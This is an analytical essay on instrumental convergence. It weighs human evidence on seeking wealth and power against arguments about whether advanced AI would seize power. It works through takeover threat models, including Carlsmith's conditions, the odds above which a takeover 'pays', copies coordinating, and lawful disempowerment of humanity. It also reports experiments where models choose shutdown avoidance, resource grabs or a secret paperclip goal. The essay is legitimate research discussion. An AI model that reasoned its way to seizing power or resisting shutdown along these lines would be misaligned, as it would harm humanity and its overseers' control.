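Another anthropologist, Christopher Boehm, argued that mocking hunters is one example of a much broader pattern. He surveyed 48 apparently egalitarian groups, according to Science (2014). In a 1993 article on them, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, he concluded that these groups have a reversed hierarchy, in which the followers dominate their leaders. They ridicule a man who gives orders, or ignore him, or replace him. As a last resort they kill him, which they can do even if he is the strongest, because he has to sleep and his neighbours own poisoned arrows. The Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders, and !Kung communities have executed extremely aggressive men.

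Boehm (1999) argues in *Hierarchy in the Forest* that humans are inclined to dominate one another, so equality lasts only as long as the weak keep uniting against the strong. Since people rarely forbid what nobody wants to do, a society that enforces equality can be evidence that people want to dominate.

This argument works only if we can observe people enforcing equality, because the enforcement is the evidence that people want to dominate. If equality alone counted as evidence, and hierarchy did too, no society could count against the claim. An equal society whose members never mocked, shunned or threatened anyone would be evidence against Boehm.

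Enforcement is also weak evidence of how many people want to dominate. Suppose that 5% of men would try to rule their camp if they could. A camp with eight men would have a 34% chance of including at least one such man. In a community of 40 men who move between camps, as the !Kung often do, the chance would be 87%. Everyone would then need customs for dealing with bullies, even though 95% of the men didn't want to rule.

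In a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, Boehm traces equality to people's dislike of being dominated, which he says one might also call a love of autonomy. In the broad sense, the followers seek power as much as the would-be chief does, because they band together to keep running their own lives. The foragers are thus better evidence that people converge on autonomy than that most people would rule others if they could.

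Boehm attributes the wish to dominate to our descent from apes that lived in hierarchies. This is the evolved-drives explanation, so his argument isn't evidence that people want to dominate *because* it would serve their other goals. Hawkes, in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies*, notes that all the great apes have male dominance hierarchies. Apes own almost nothing, so a lack of wealth can't be the whole reason foragers lack chiefs.

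### How equal the equal societies are

*Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) checked Boehm's account against 666 paragraphs of ethnography on four African peoples: the Hadza, the Mbuti, the San (who include the !Kung) and the Okiek of East Africa. The four probably don't share a recent common ancestor, so Galton's problem is less serious than usual. But the researchers chose them partly because they were central to the theory of egalitarian societies, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such equality is.

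In the three immediate-return groups, Thomson and colleagues found coalitions that suppressed anyone who tried to rise above the rest. The Hadza relied less on coalitions than the other two groups did, and more on moving away and on everyone's fear of being shot. The Okiek, whose economy is closer to delayed-return, had fewer ways of keeping people equal. Their lineages hold rights to the honey on their land, and sons inherit hives. About 5% of the relevant paragraphs on the Okiek mentioned people moving away, compared with 24% to 48% for the other three groups. !Kung groups that have settled in one place have developed central leaders and differences in wealth.

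This is roughly what we would expect if people seek wealth and rank when these become useful enough and easy enough to get. Unlike meat, honey and cattle keep their value, and a man with hives can't easily move away from a bossy neighbour. Imitation explains less, because the Hadza trade and intermarry with the Datoga, herders who inherit wealth and formal leadership, but have not copied either custom.

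Foraging by itself doesn't make people equal. Peoples of North America's Pacific coast lived on wild salmon, which they dried and stored, and they had nobles and slaves. McCall and Widerquist (2015), in *The Evolution of Equality*, criticize the old assumption that equality was universal among foragers and therefore innate. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, found that even societies famous for being equal often have inequalities in seven areas, including leadership, gender, property and number of children. They propose to call a society egalitarian if its circumstances let most people secure their own resources, status and autonomy. On that definition, societies are egalitarian because nearly everyone pursues these things with some success, not because people turn them down.

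Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* describes an experiment with the Hadza that removed the enforcement. In 2019, researchers visited 11 camps and gave 117 adults tokens worth one banana chip each, either more or fewer than another person in the camp had. Participants could give tokens to the other person or take some without that person knowing who had done it. When they started with less, 59% took tokens, often more than they needed to have an equal number. When they started with more, 41% gave some away and 30% took more. More than a fifth of the time, people took everything.

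The researchers conclude that the Hadza share mainly because others demand and expect it, rather than because they love equality. That seems right, but the same figures count against a crude reading of Boehm. About 70% of those who were ahead took nothing more, although it was free and nobody would find out. They may have doubted the secrecy, or thought a banana chip wasn't worth feeling guilty about. The figures are also about taking food from people, which is different from ruling them.

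Trigger, in *All People Are [Not] Good* (2003), reports that enforcement by gossip and ridicule worked even in Iroquoian towns of more than 1,500 people, where families who felt pushed around could leave. But in every early civilization he compared, those in charge used force to gain and protect wealth, and took far more than the work of government required. Ridicule stops hurting rulers once they control the news and can punish their critics.

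This fits the view that enforcement had been holding ambition back. But rulers are a selected group, so we can infer little from their greed about what their subjects would have done. Trigger himself thought that such a uniform pattern pointed towards human biology.

### Ascetics, early retirees and donors

Jain monks give up their possessions without any coalition forcing them to. Monks of the Digambara ("sky-clad") sect give up even their clothes. They keep little more than a water gourd and a whisk for brushing insects aside, and they eat what lay people offer them. If a monk's final goal is freedom from desire, money would make him less likely to reach it. In the inequality, *p* is then lower than *q*, so even the usefulness claim fails for money and this goal, though such goals are rare.

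Some of what looks like renunciation is closer to delegation. A monk doesn't have to farm or own food because lay people do, and they feed him. Religious orders that tried to do without property altogether found that someone still had to own what they used, and several of them grew rich. Ascetics also take vows, which protect a goal against a later change of heart, and keeping one's final goals intact is on Bostrom's list of convergent values. Renunciation can bring status and influence too. Simeon Stylites probably didn't climb his pillar in fifth-century Syria for that reason, but during the more than 35 years he spent on top of it, pilgrims came to see him and emperors asked for his advice.

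People who plan to retire early behave much more as the thesis predicts. Many aim to save 25 times what they spend in a year because, judging by past investment returns, they could then live on about 4% of their savings annually. Someone who lives on $30,000 a year needs $750,000, and someone on $80,000 needs $2 million. At a 5% return after inflation, a person who saves half of their income reaches their target in about 17 years, while a person who saves a tenth needs about 51.

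These people may pursue money harder than their colleagues, but they plan to stop at an amount that depends on what they want the money for. A target is only a plan, which weakens this evidence. Some people raise their target as they get closer, and others find that they would rather keep their job. A strong test would be to record people's targets when they start saving and check 20 years later how many stopped there.

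Others give up a fortune they already have. In 2022 Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the clothing company Patagonia, and his family gave away the company, which was worth about $3 billion. The nonvoting shares, 98% of the total, went to an environmental organization, and the voting shares went to a trust that the family helps to oversee. The family gave up the money but kept much of the control, as people would if they cared more about what the company does than about being rich.

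### People who earn in order to give

A person who wants no more money for himself can still have good reason to seek it, because he can give it away. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers in 1760 to gain all they could, save all they could and give all they could. In another sermon he described an early Methodist at Oxford, usually thought to be Wesley himself, who received £30 one year, lived on £28 and gave away the rest. Over the next three years his income rose to £60, £90 and £120, but he still lived on £28 and gave away the rest.

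In the early 2010s the philosopher William MacAskill and 80,000 Hours, the careers organization he co-founded, gave the idea a new name, "earning to give". They encouraged some graduates to take highly paid jobs and donate much of their pay. Matt Wage, a philosophy student at Princeton, joined a trading firm and within about a year was giving away roughly half his earnings.

An altruist who becomes a trader to earn money to give away may sit next to a trader who wants a yacht. It is hard to find a clearer case of instrumental convergence among people, because their goals differ and the altruist can say exactly how the job serves his. He may not be telling the whole truth, though, since someone who always wanted to be a trader might use earning to give to justify the choice.

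By 2015, 80,000 Hours was advising that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long run, partly because it thought that good causes now needed skilled people more than money. That lowered *p* − *q* for the donors who agreed, which made it possible to test their motives. Those who had wanted a high salary only as a means should then have considered leaving for other work, while those who liked being rich should have stayed.

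Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known person to take up earning to give. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, after billions of dollars of customers' money had gone missing. People still dispute how sincerely he held his stated goals. If he did hold them, they gave him no reason to think he had enough money, and only other values, such as honesty, could have stopped him, as they stop Thorstad from robbing a bank.

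### Seven reasons to stop

Strictly speaking, everyone who turns down wealth or power counts against the pursuit claim in the circumstances where they did it, even if we can explain why they refused. We can use the explanation to work out which other agents would also refuse, and in which other circumstances.

| Why they don't seek more | What would reveal it | What happens to the pursuit claim | Would an artificial agent share it? |
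|---|---|---|---|
| Their goal is already satisfied | They start again when the goal grows | It holds until the agent has enough | Only if its goal has a limit and it doesn't keep checking |
| The price is too high | They accept when the effort or expense falls | It holds only for cheap means | Less often, since effort doesn't tire it |
| Success is unlikely | They try when their odds improve | It holds only for agents with a real chance | Yes, until it becomes capable enough |
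| They have a competing value | They refuse even when the means is free, safe and sure to help | It fails for these agents | Only if its training produced such a value |
| Others would punish them | They take more when nobody can see or retaliate | It holds only for agents that others can't control | Only while people can detect and stop it |
| They don't plan far ahead | They seek what pays off today but not what pays off later | It holds only for agents that plan | Yes, if it cares only about the task at hand |
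| Someone else does the work | They seek the means when the provider stops | It holds if we count means that others obtain for them | Yes, while it can rely on the provider |

Most real cases belong in more than one row. A !Kung hunter who plays down his kill may fear ridicule, know that he couldn't keep the meat anyway and sincerely dislike boasting. A nurse who doesn't want to run the hospital may hate meetings, doubt that she would get the job and trust the current director to do it well.

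People may turn down power because it is too burdensome or because it conflicts with something else they value. Both reasons enter the inequality through *c*, but the difference between them matters most for prediction. If the nurse objects only to the meetings, an assistant who attended them for her would change her mind, but no such help would if she thinks it wrong to have that much say over other people's lives. Only a competing value gives a reason to expect restraint from an agent that is capable, patient and beyond anyone's control. Even a satisfied goal is less reliable, because such an agent might seek more wealth or power to protect what it has.

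### Can anything count against the thesis?

A believer in instrumental convergence could use these seven explanations to explain away any refusal of wealth or power. No observation could then count against the theory, which is a fault Karl Popper criticised in other theories. The objection is serious, and it is fair against anyone who picks the explanation after seeing the behaviour.

But making excuses for people who turn down wealth and power, such as monks and contented shopkeepers, also weakens the evidence from people who seek them, such as bankers and kings. Suppose a believer in convergence gives a 90% chance that a person with a certain kind of project will seek promotion, while a rival theory predicts 50%. Each person who seeks promotion is then evidence for convergence by 1.8 to 1, and each who doesn't is evidence against it by 5 to 1. If the believer allows for all seven excuses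 and lowers the 90% to 55%, both ratios fall to about 1.1 to 1.

A better defence is to test the excuses, since most of them predict how people would act if their circumstances changed. Researchers could ask people about their projects, then offer them money that is free, legal, private, immediate and enough to make a real difference to the project. This would rule out price, poor odds, punishment and short planning as explanations for refusal, and the interviews would identify people whose projects were already complete or being carried out by someone else. If most of the remaining people still refused, that would be strong evidence against even the moderate form of the pursuit claim. If nearly everyone accepted, but people whose projects needed money would give up no more for it than people whose projects didn't, the pursuit claim would still hold but the convergence explanation for it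 would fail.

Competing values are the one loophole in this test, because one can always invent a value to explain a refusal. Researchers would have to find evidence of that value in other behavior. For example, someone who turned down money out of humility should also avoid prizes and praise.

Two earlier findings come fairly close to this test. Most people turned down the largest prize in the imaginary lottery, and some participants would pay to avoid influence over strangers. Neither finding weakens the moderate claim much, because the lottery players still wanted a lot of money and the influence served no purpose.

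A society would count against instrumental convergence if its people could store wealth, couldn't easily leave and had no way of punishing upstarts, yet stayed equal for many generations. Trigger looked for something similar among early civilizations and did not find it. He mentions that other archaeologists had proposed Teotihuacan in Mexico, which may have had no king, and the cities of the Indus Valley, which may have had no state. He was sceptical because scholars had once imagined the Maya as peaceful farmers under gentle priests, and had dropped that view after learning to read Maya inscriptions. But nobody could read the Indus script when he wrote, so those cities remained a possible counterexample.

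## Carrying the result from people to artificial agents

People have drawn two opposite forecasts about artificial agents from human behavior. Some argue that because people with very different goals seek money, respect and influence, artificial agents will too. Others argue that because hardly anyone tries to rule the world, artificial agents need not try either. Both observations about people are true, so any mistake must be in the inference from people to artificial agents.

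The first forecast assumes that people seek power because it serves their other goals. If they seek it mostly because they evolved a taste for it, a machine with a different history may lack that taste. The second forecast assumes that whatever restrains people would also restrain a machine. If a man doesn't rob banks because a guard would catch him, his restraint is no evidence of what someone who couldn't be caught would do. Restraint that comes from thinking robbery is wrong is better evidence, but only about agents that have also come to think so.

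How much carries over depends on six differences:

| | Most people | What could be true of an artificial agent |
|---|---|---|
| Range of goals | They want much the same things, such as family, comfort and respect | It wants something no person wants, and can always use more resources for it |
| Odds of success | They have no realistic chance of ruling the world | It has a good chance, if it is far more capable than we are |
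| Dependence on others | They need other people for food, company and almost every project | It needs nobody, once machines can run the mines and power stations |
| Copying | They have one body, which dies | It runs as many copies, which cooperate and outlive the loss of any one |
| Punishment | They fear prison, poverty and death | It fears shutdown only if that would set back its goals |
| Competing values | They dislike hurting others | It dislikes this only if its training had that result |

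The right-hand column lists only possibilities. A machine could also have modest goals, depend entirely on its owners and care about people more than most of us do.

### How much easier would it have to be?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, supports the second forecast with an example from her own life. One of her goals is some good romance, and she doubts that taking over the universe is the best way to get it. If she could have the universe without any effort, she would take it, since it would probably help. But taking it over would require vast resources and be very hard to do, so she calls the idea "entirely laughable" as a step towards almost any human goal. Her argument depends on this difficulty, whereas Thorstad thinks most people would find ruling the world unappealing anyway.

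Grace agrees that taking over the world would probably be easier for a superhuman machine than for her, since the machine would be better able to destroy humanity and survive without it. But takeover would have to be so much easier that a laughable plan became the machine's best option. She says that how much easier it would be is a quantitative, empirical question, and she thinks the usual argument for AI risk skips it.

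An invented example shows why the quantities matter. Suppose that an agent can achieve 60% of its goal by lawful means, such as trade and persuasion. If it seizes power and succeeds, it will achieve 95%. If it tries and fails, it will achieve nothing. Let *s* be its chance of success. Seizing power is the better plan only if

0.95*s* > 0.60,

which means that *s* must be above about 63%. A weak agent with a 5% chance can expect to achieve only about 5% of its goal by seizing power, so it trades. A strong agent with a 90% chance can expect about 86%, so it seizes power. The two agents have the same goal and reason equally well. Someone who had watched only the weak agent would have seen years of honest trading and might have trusted the strong one.

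Now suppose that the agent minds the harm that an attempt would do to others as much as losing half of its goal. It should then seize power only if 0.95*s* − 0.50 is greater than 0.60. This is impossible, because even certain success would leave it with 0.45, which is less than the 0.60 it can have by trading. The same holds for any harm that the agent counts as 0.35 or more, so the agent doesn't have to be exceptionally altruistic.

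Fear of punishment works differently. If a failed attempt costs the agent *F*, and it doesn't mind harming others, it should seize power when

*s* > (0.60 + *F*) / (0.95 + *F*).

The right-hand side stays below 1 no matter how large *F* is, so punishment can deter an agent only if the agent might lose.

| Change to the example | Odds above which seizing power pays |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Failure costs 0.5 | 76% |
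| Failure costs 5 | 94% |
| Lawful means achieve 85% of the goal | 89% |
| The agent minds the harm as a loss of 0.2 | 84% |
| The agent minds the harm as a loss of 0.5 | Never |

Nearly everyone who has ever lived was a weak agent in this sense, and most people would also not want to cause the harm, so either their weakness or their concern about the harm could explain their restraint.

### Would the odds keep rising?

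Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, think Grace is wrong to focus mostly on what a system somewhat more capable than the best human could do. They expect developers to keep building more capable systems, because some things people want, such as an end to all diseases, are very hard to achieve. Competition also makes tasks harder. A party might win one election with an AI that places advertisements well, but once its opponent has a similar system, the party will need a better one. Jenner and Treutlein expect that people will eventually want things that are harder to achieve than disempowering humanity. If they are right, *s* will eventually pass the threshold for some system, whether the threshold is 63% or another value.

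Jenner and Treutlein also disagree with Grace about time. She points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. She adds that people often have goals that are years away but rarely a century away, so there may be little demand for machines with very long-term goals. Jenner and Treutlein reply that a machine able to take over within a year could do so for a goal only a few years away, and they think it would need less than a year.

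One reader of their response objected that human defences will improve as well. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a modern force could probably have done it with far fewer. But no single soldier today could take over even a small city, because other people have modern weapons too. Groups of soldiers do sometimes seize whole countries, but many coups fail because the plotters can't rely on one another. Someone who breaks an oath to the government may also break a promise to fellow plotters.

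The odds of success therefore depend partly on whether AI systems would work together against people. Copies of one system have much more in common than the officers of an army do. A few would-be tyrants among a million people face a large majority who don't want a tyrant, whereas nearly all of a million copies of one system might join an attempt, or none might. Human history contains nothing quite like such uniformity, although copies with different tasks and information might disagree.

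Grace also argues that people get most of their power from one another, so great intelligence may not lead to great power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in modern America who can order drinks from across the ocean. In modern society, an IQ of 130 brings in very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than an average one. A machine that likewise relied on society would have only as much power as people allowed it. It might not be able to own property, and its wages, if any, might go to its owner.

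This argument is strong for a single machine that is somewhat cleverer than a person, but weaker for a large number of such machines, since they could form their own society. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating.

### Corporations and governments

Grace's best-known objection is that the standard argument for AI risk would also apply to corporations. She restates the argument with "corporations" in place of "AI systems". Corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goal. One that cares only about revenue may be useful for a while, then gain enough influence to harm society openly. Corporations can also do things far beyond any individual's ability. The argument therefore implies that corporations are on their way to taking control of the future,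 yet few people think they threaten human survival.

One could answer that the people in corporations restrain them, or that corporations aren't intelligent or coherent enough to take over. Grace replies that anyone who thinks so should write these conditions into the argument about AI, so that it applies to machines and not to corporations.

Jenner and Treutlein name one such condition: a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than the rest of humanity. Its employees are a small fraction of all people, only partly share its aims, and are hard to coordinate. The oil companies that Jensen studied fit this description, since their managers spent much of the owners' money on their own plans. A system of copies that all had the same goal would not lose strength in this way.

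Another reply to Grace argues that governments are a better comparison than companies. If the most capable AI systems pose the greatest danger, we should compare them with the most powerful human organizations, and the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have also seized great power over their own people, with disastrous results. No government has ruled everyone or lasted forever, but the reply's author thinks it plausible, though not probable, that new technology could change this.

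The author imagines that we contact a second Earth where no organization is larger than a family, and its people ask us whether larger ones would be dangerous. It would be a mistake to tell them about our companies but not our governments. The author considers it unclear whether governments' record supports the argument for AI risk or undermines it, and doesn't claim that it proves Grace wrong.

Companies also look harmless partly because governments restrain them. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, and some companies might keep them if they could. The English East India Company had its own army and came to rule much of India. The good behaviour of today's companies is therefore partly evidence of how organizations act when something stronger restrains them, and it would be reassuring about AI only if something stronger restrained the AI too.

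The comparison with governments isn't perfect either. A democratic government has to answer to its citizens, and even a dictatorship consists of people who need the country to have food and clean air, which a machine might not need.

### Trade, law and war

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that sceptics and believers alike pay too little attention to lawful ways of gaining power. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. Seizing power instead would mean an expensive war against everyone whose goals would suffer, including other AIs, and if it lost, it might lose everything. Barnett thinks trade and compromise are the better plan for most agents. If there are wars, he expects each side to include both people and AIs.

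If Barnett is right, lawful means achieve more than the 60% in the example, failure is worse for the agent, and *s* is lower. His argument doesn't require the agent to be kind. He points out that people already live peacefully beside others whose values they don't share, and we need criminal law largely because people want different things.

Barnett also argues from history that if powerful agents generally had good reason to take over from anyone with different values, we would have seen far more violent attempts than we have. This argument is more convincing for individuals than for states, which have no stronger body enforcing laws on them and have attempted conquest many times. So the record suggests that trade is usually better than seizure where someone enforces the law or the other side can defend itself. It is weaker evidence about an agent too strong for law enforcement or resistance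 to matter.

Barnett's critics cited the Neanderthals, who had every reason to fight back against modern humans. Trade would have been safer for both sides, and no single person was in charge of the humans. The Neanderthals died out anyway, probably in large part because of what humans did. Barnett replied that this shows only that one population *sometimes* displaces another, not that it does so by default. He added that the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is rather weak.

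Another critic thinks this kind of optimism overlooks people's strong desire to fit in, which is why most people rarely work out deceptive schemes, even profitable ones. If so, commerce depends on people's values as well as on courts and police, and it might not work as well among agents that didn't care about fitting in.

The lawful route could also end badly for people. AI systems might come to own almost everything without breaking the law, then use legitimate means to reduce people's rights and eventually their numbers, until only a few people were left, living in something like a nature reserve. Barnett worries much less about peaceful takeovers than violent ones, partly because he thinks AIs may come to matter morally as much as humans do. But the catastrophic pursuit claim is about whether humanity permanently loses power, even if no one breaks the law. His argument therefore gives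 agents a reason to avoid violence, but not necessarily to stop seeking power.

### What a takeover attempt requires

Also in 2024, Joseph Carlsmith proposed a framework that brings these considerations together. He asks what would have to be true for an AI to make a rational choice to try to take over the world, and sorts the conditions into three groups:

1. **Planning.** The AI can make plans, acts on them, sticks to them and considers plans that involve taking over.
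2. **Goals.** It cares about some outcome in the world, and over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be of use.
3. **Incentives.** Its best plan for taking over is better, by its own standards, than its best plan that doesn't involve taking over.

People often fail the planning conditions. For example, many decide to go to the gym every day and then don't. Someone who has to fetch coffee won't consider conquering the world to make sure they get it, and would reject the plan if they thought of it. The goal conditions matter too, because an agent that must deliver the coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes six minutes to complete.

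Carlsmith breaks the incentives into five factors. In the notation of the example, they are the value of the best plan without a takeover (*L*), the value of a successful takeover (*A*), the agent's chance of success (*s*), the cost of failing (*F*) and its dislike of what it would have to do along the way (*h*). A takeover is worth attempting when

*s* × *A* − (1 − *s*) × *F* − *h* > *L*.

He thinks that the classic argument for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily and in many different ways. If *s* is close to 1, the consequences of failing hardly matter. If there are many ways to take over, the agent can look for one that it doesn't object to, which brings *h* close to zero. For example, an agent that refused to kill anyone might not object to building another machine that would. The only remaining condition is that *A* is greater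 than *L*, which almost any use for extra power will satisfy.

Without this assumption, the other factors matter again. Carlsmith applies this to a version of Bostrom's paperclip example in which the AI has to make just one paperclip. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that it has done so. Taking over the world to check could raise its confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the attempt carried even a 1% risk that someone would shut it down and destroy the paperclip, it would do better not to try.

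The value of success also depends on what would be left to rule. Someone might like to own a peaceful, prosperous kingdom, but not if they had to destroy it with nuclear weapons to get it. Seeking power may also interfere with an agent's other goals. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip and also to spend the week with their family. A month-long campaign to conquer the world would help slightly with the paperclip but ruin the week with their family.

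The people and organizations in earlier studies often refused power when they had enough, feared failure or disliked what it would take. Their behavior is therefore evidence about *L*, *F* and *h*, but it shows almost nothing about what agents do when *s* is close to 1. *h* may also differ for a machine, although Carlsmith thinks that even imprecise training against lying and hurting people might be enough to prevent a takeover if there are only a few ways to carry one out.

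### When power is hard to rank

In the example so far, we have assumed that we know which option gives the agent more power. Tarsney shows why this is often unclear. He treats power as the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes, and that we know nothing about which outcomes it prefers.

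If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position also lets the agent get at least slightly more of whatever it wants, the agent is practically certain to choose it, even at a small risk. Money and energy come close to giving an agent this kind of advantage.

But most real options close off some possibilities that others leave open. Suppose that a committee is about to choose one of four sites for a factory, each with an equal chance. An agent can have either a veto, which rules out one site and leaves the others with a probability of 1/3 each, or a lobbyist, who raises the probability of one site to 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each. The numbers follow one of Tarsney's proofs, although the factory doesn't. The agent's chance of getting what it wants is as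 follows:

| | Wants to keep the factory away from one site | Wants the factory on one site |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Lobbyist | 0.83 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please should choose the veto, and one that is hard to please should choose the lobbyist. Unless we know which kind of goal is more common, we can't say which option most agents would choose. Tarsney's proof that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options relies on cases like this.

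The problem disappears for an agent that could have absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. With that power, an agent doesn't have to choose between a veto and a lobbyist, because it can put the factory where it likes. No agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer another option to absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about agents within reach of such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, the thesis may predict rather little.

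This makes it harder to learn about machines from people, because we have billions of cases in the range where the thesis predicts least and hardly any where it predicts most. The closest are absolute monarchs and dictators, but they were mortal and depended on soldiers and tax collectors who could turn against them. They are also not a random sample of people.

Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals. An agent might dislike seeking power, for instance. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so power may still be the better bet. But developers choose how to train their systems, and their choices could make a dislike much more likely. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most ways of arranging a car's parts don't produce a working car, but that is no reason to expect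 the next car off the production line to fail. It is an open question whether anyone can shape an AI's motives as reliably as manufacturers build cars.

Tarsney also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. Four friends ordering a pizza might all like the same toppings, and each might be willing to give way to anyone who suggested something else. In that case, all four have absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and won't give way can't all have such power.

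### One narrow goal or many motives

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, doubts that AI systems will be the kind of agent these arguments describe. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that this argument rests on a hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He still takes the dangers of AI seriously. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him asking readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" with a population of 50 million appearing in about 2027.

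Amodei says that real models are far more complex psychologically, and that they inherit many human-like motives from the text they learn from. Anthropic gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her friend David for a reference, and David writes a lukewarm one to protect his own ambitions. To continue the story, a model has to represent what both characters want, much as a novelist would. If models acquire motives this way, human behaviour is directly relevant to them because they would be copying it, not because of instrumental convergence. The motives they copy could include self-interest like David's.

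Amodei also lists dangers that don't depend on seeking power as a means. In a passage that *soup of numbers and operations* reproduces, he suggests a model might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat everyone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, has long used the example of a machine that wants only paperclips. He says the machine has a single goal only to make the example easier to explain. A machine that wanted paperclips, staples, giant clocks and a hundred other things would need just as much matter and energy. If it soon satisfied most of these goals, it would use nearly everything left for whichever goal was slowest to satisfy.

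Yudkowsky is right about goals of this kind, but Amodei's point is stronger for other motives. The number of things an agent wants matters less than whether one of them concerns how it treats others. Adding a strong objection to hurting people changes *h* in the inequality, whereas adding staples to a list of products does not. In the example, an objection worth 0.35 was enough to rule out seizing power, however likely the attempt was to succeed.

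Even that may not be enough if the agent cares far more about its other goals. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping" and thinks nobody has given good reason to expect it. Suppose everything in the example except the harm becomes ten times as important to the agent. Lawful means are now worth 6.0 and a successful seizure 9.5, while the harm still counts as 0.5. Seizing power is then the better choice if its chance of success is above (6.0 + 0.5) / 9.5, or about 68%. The harm, which previously ruled out seizing power completely, now raises that threshold by only about five percentage points.

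The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more fundamental reply in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. He imagines an optimist who points out that practically none of the minds we have met, human or artificial, are ruthless. Byrnes answers that a machine can do impressive things either by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that will bring about a given result. He argues that a machine that imitates people picks up their scruples along with their skills, while one that searches looks for ways around those scruples, so that "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

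People also search for ways to get what they want, but Byrnes thinks evolution gave us social instincts that usually keep us from being ruthless. In his view, the restraint of ordinary people shows how agents with these instincts behave, and nobody yet knows how to build the instincts into a machine. He thinks language models seem decent mainly because they imitate us, but he expects superintelligence to depend on search, whether it develops from language models or from something else.

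Some of his readers thought this draws too sharp a line. Developers already train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, so a model might become a searcher while keeping the human-like motives it began with. They also argued that a sufficiently good imitator should be able to invent new things, since people do. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of models spend thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. To make progress, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. He thinks this method would have to favour whatever gets results, and would gradually replace what the models had learned from people.

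Other readers of Amodei's essay defend him by arguing that an agent can understand an argument without acting on it. A programming system might recognize that ruling the world would improve its chances of finishing a piece of software, and still just write the software because that is what its training shaped it to do. Similarly, many people could follow a valid argument for taking over the world without feeling moved to act on it.

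The usual answer is that this restraint limits what an agent can achieve. If a power-seeking agent can achieve more, somebody will eventually build one, perhaps with much less effort than the restrained agent took. A community of foragers can cope with an occasional would-be chief because he is no stronger than the rest of them together. Likewise, whether people and restrained machines could cope with an unrestrained machine would depend on how strong it was compared with all of them.

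## Comparing people with today's AI models

Researchers can give an AI model the same task hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, which they can't do with a king or an oil company. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have used this method to test whether models pursue resources, influence or their own survival. The results somewhat resemble the human ones in some respects. But language models learn from human writing, so they may be reproducing human behavior rather than providing independent evidence.

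### Imitation, reward or reasoning

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of which people wrote. Its developers then train it towards the behaviour they want. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgements shape every stage of this training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished system. A model that takes extra resources may therefore be imitating people or fictional characters, repeating what its training rewarded, or working out that the resources would help with its task. Only the last of these would be an example of instrumental convergence.

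Models seem to imitate stories about AI. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe asking Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They wrote the start of its reasoning themselves, using a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal, so the model probably took it from familiar stories about AI. Writing about instrumental convergence may therefore cause some of the behaviour it predicts.

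In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four fairly small models from scratch on different text about AI. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each of which described a situation and offered two actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, would help with many goals. For about two-thirds of the questions, the researchers had written documents about similar situations and added them to the training text of two of the models.

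| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, questions with related documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The misaligned action was equally useful in all four rows, so its usefulness can't explain the differences between them. Some of the effect also survived later training. When the prompt asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on well-behaved examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on misbehaving examples ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, so later training doesn't simply preserve the effects of what a model has read.

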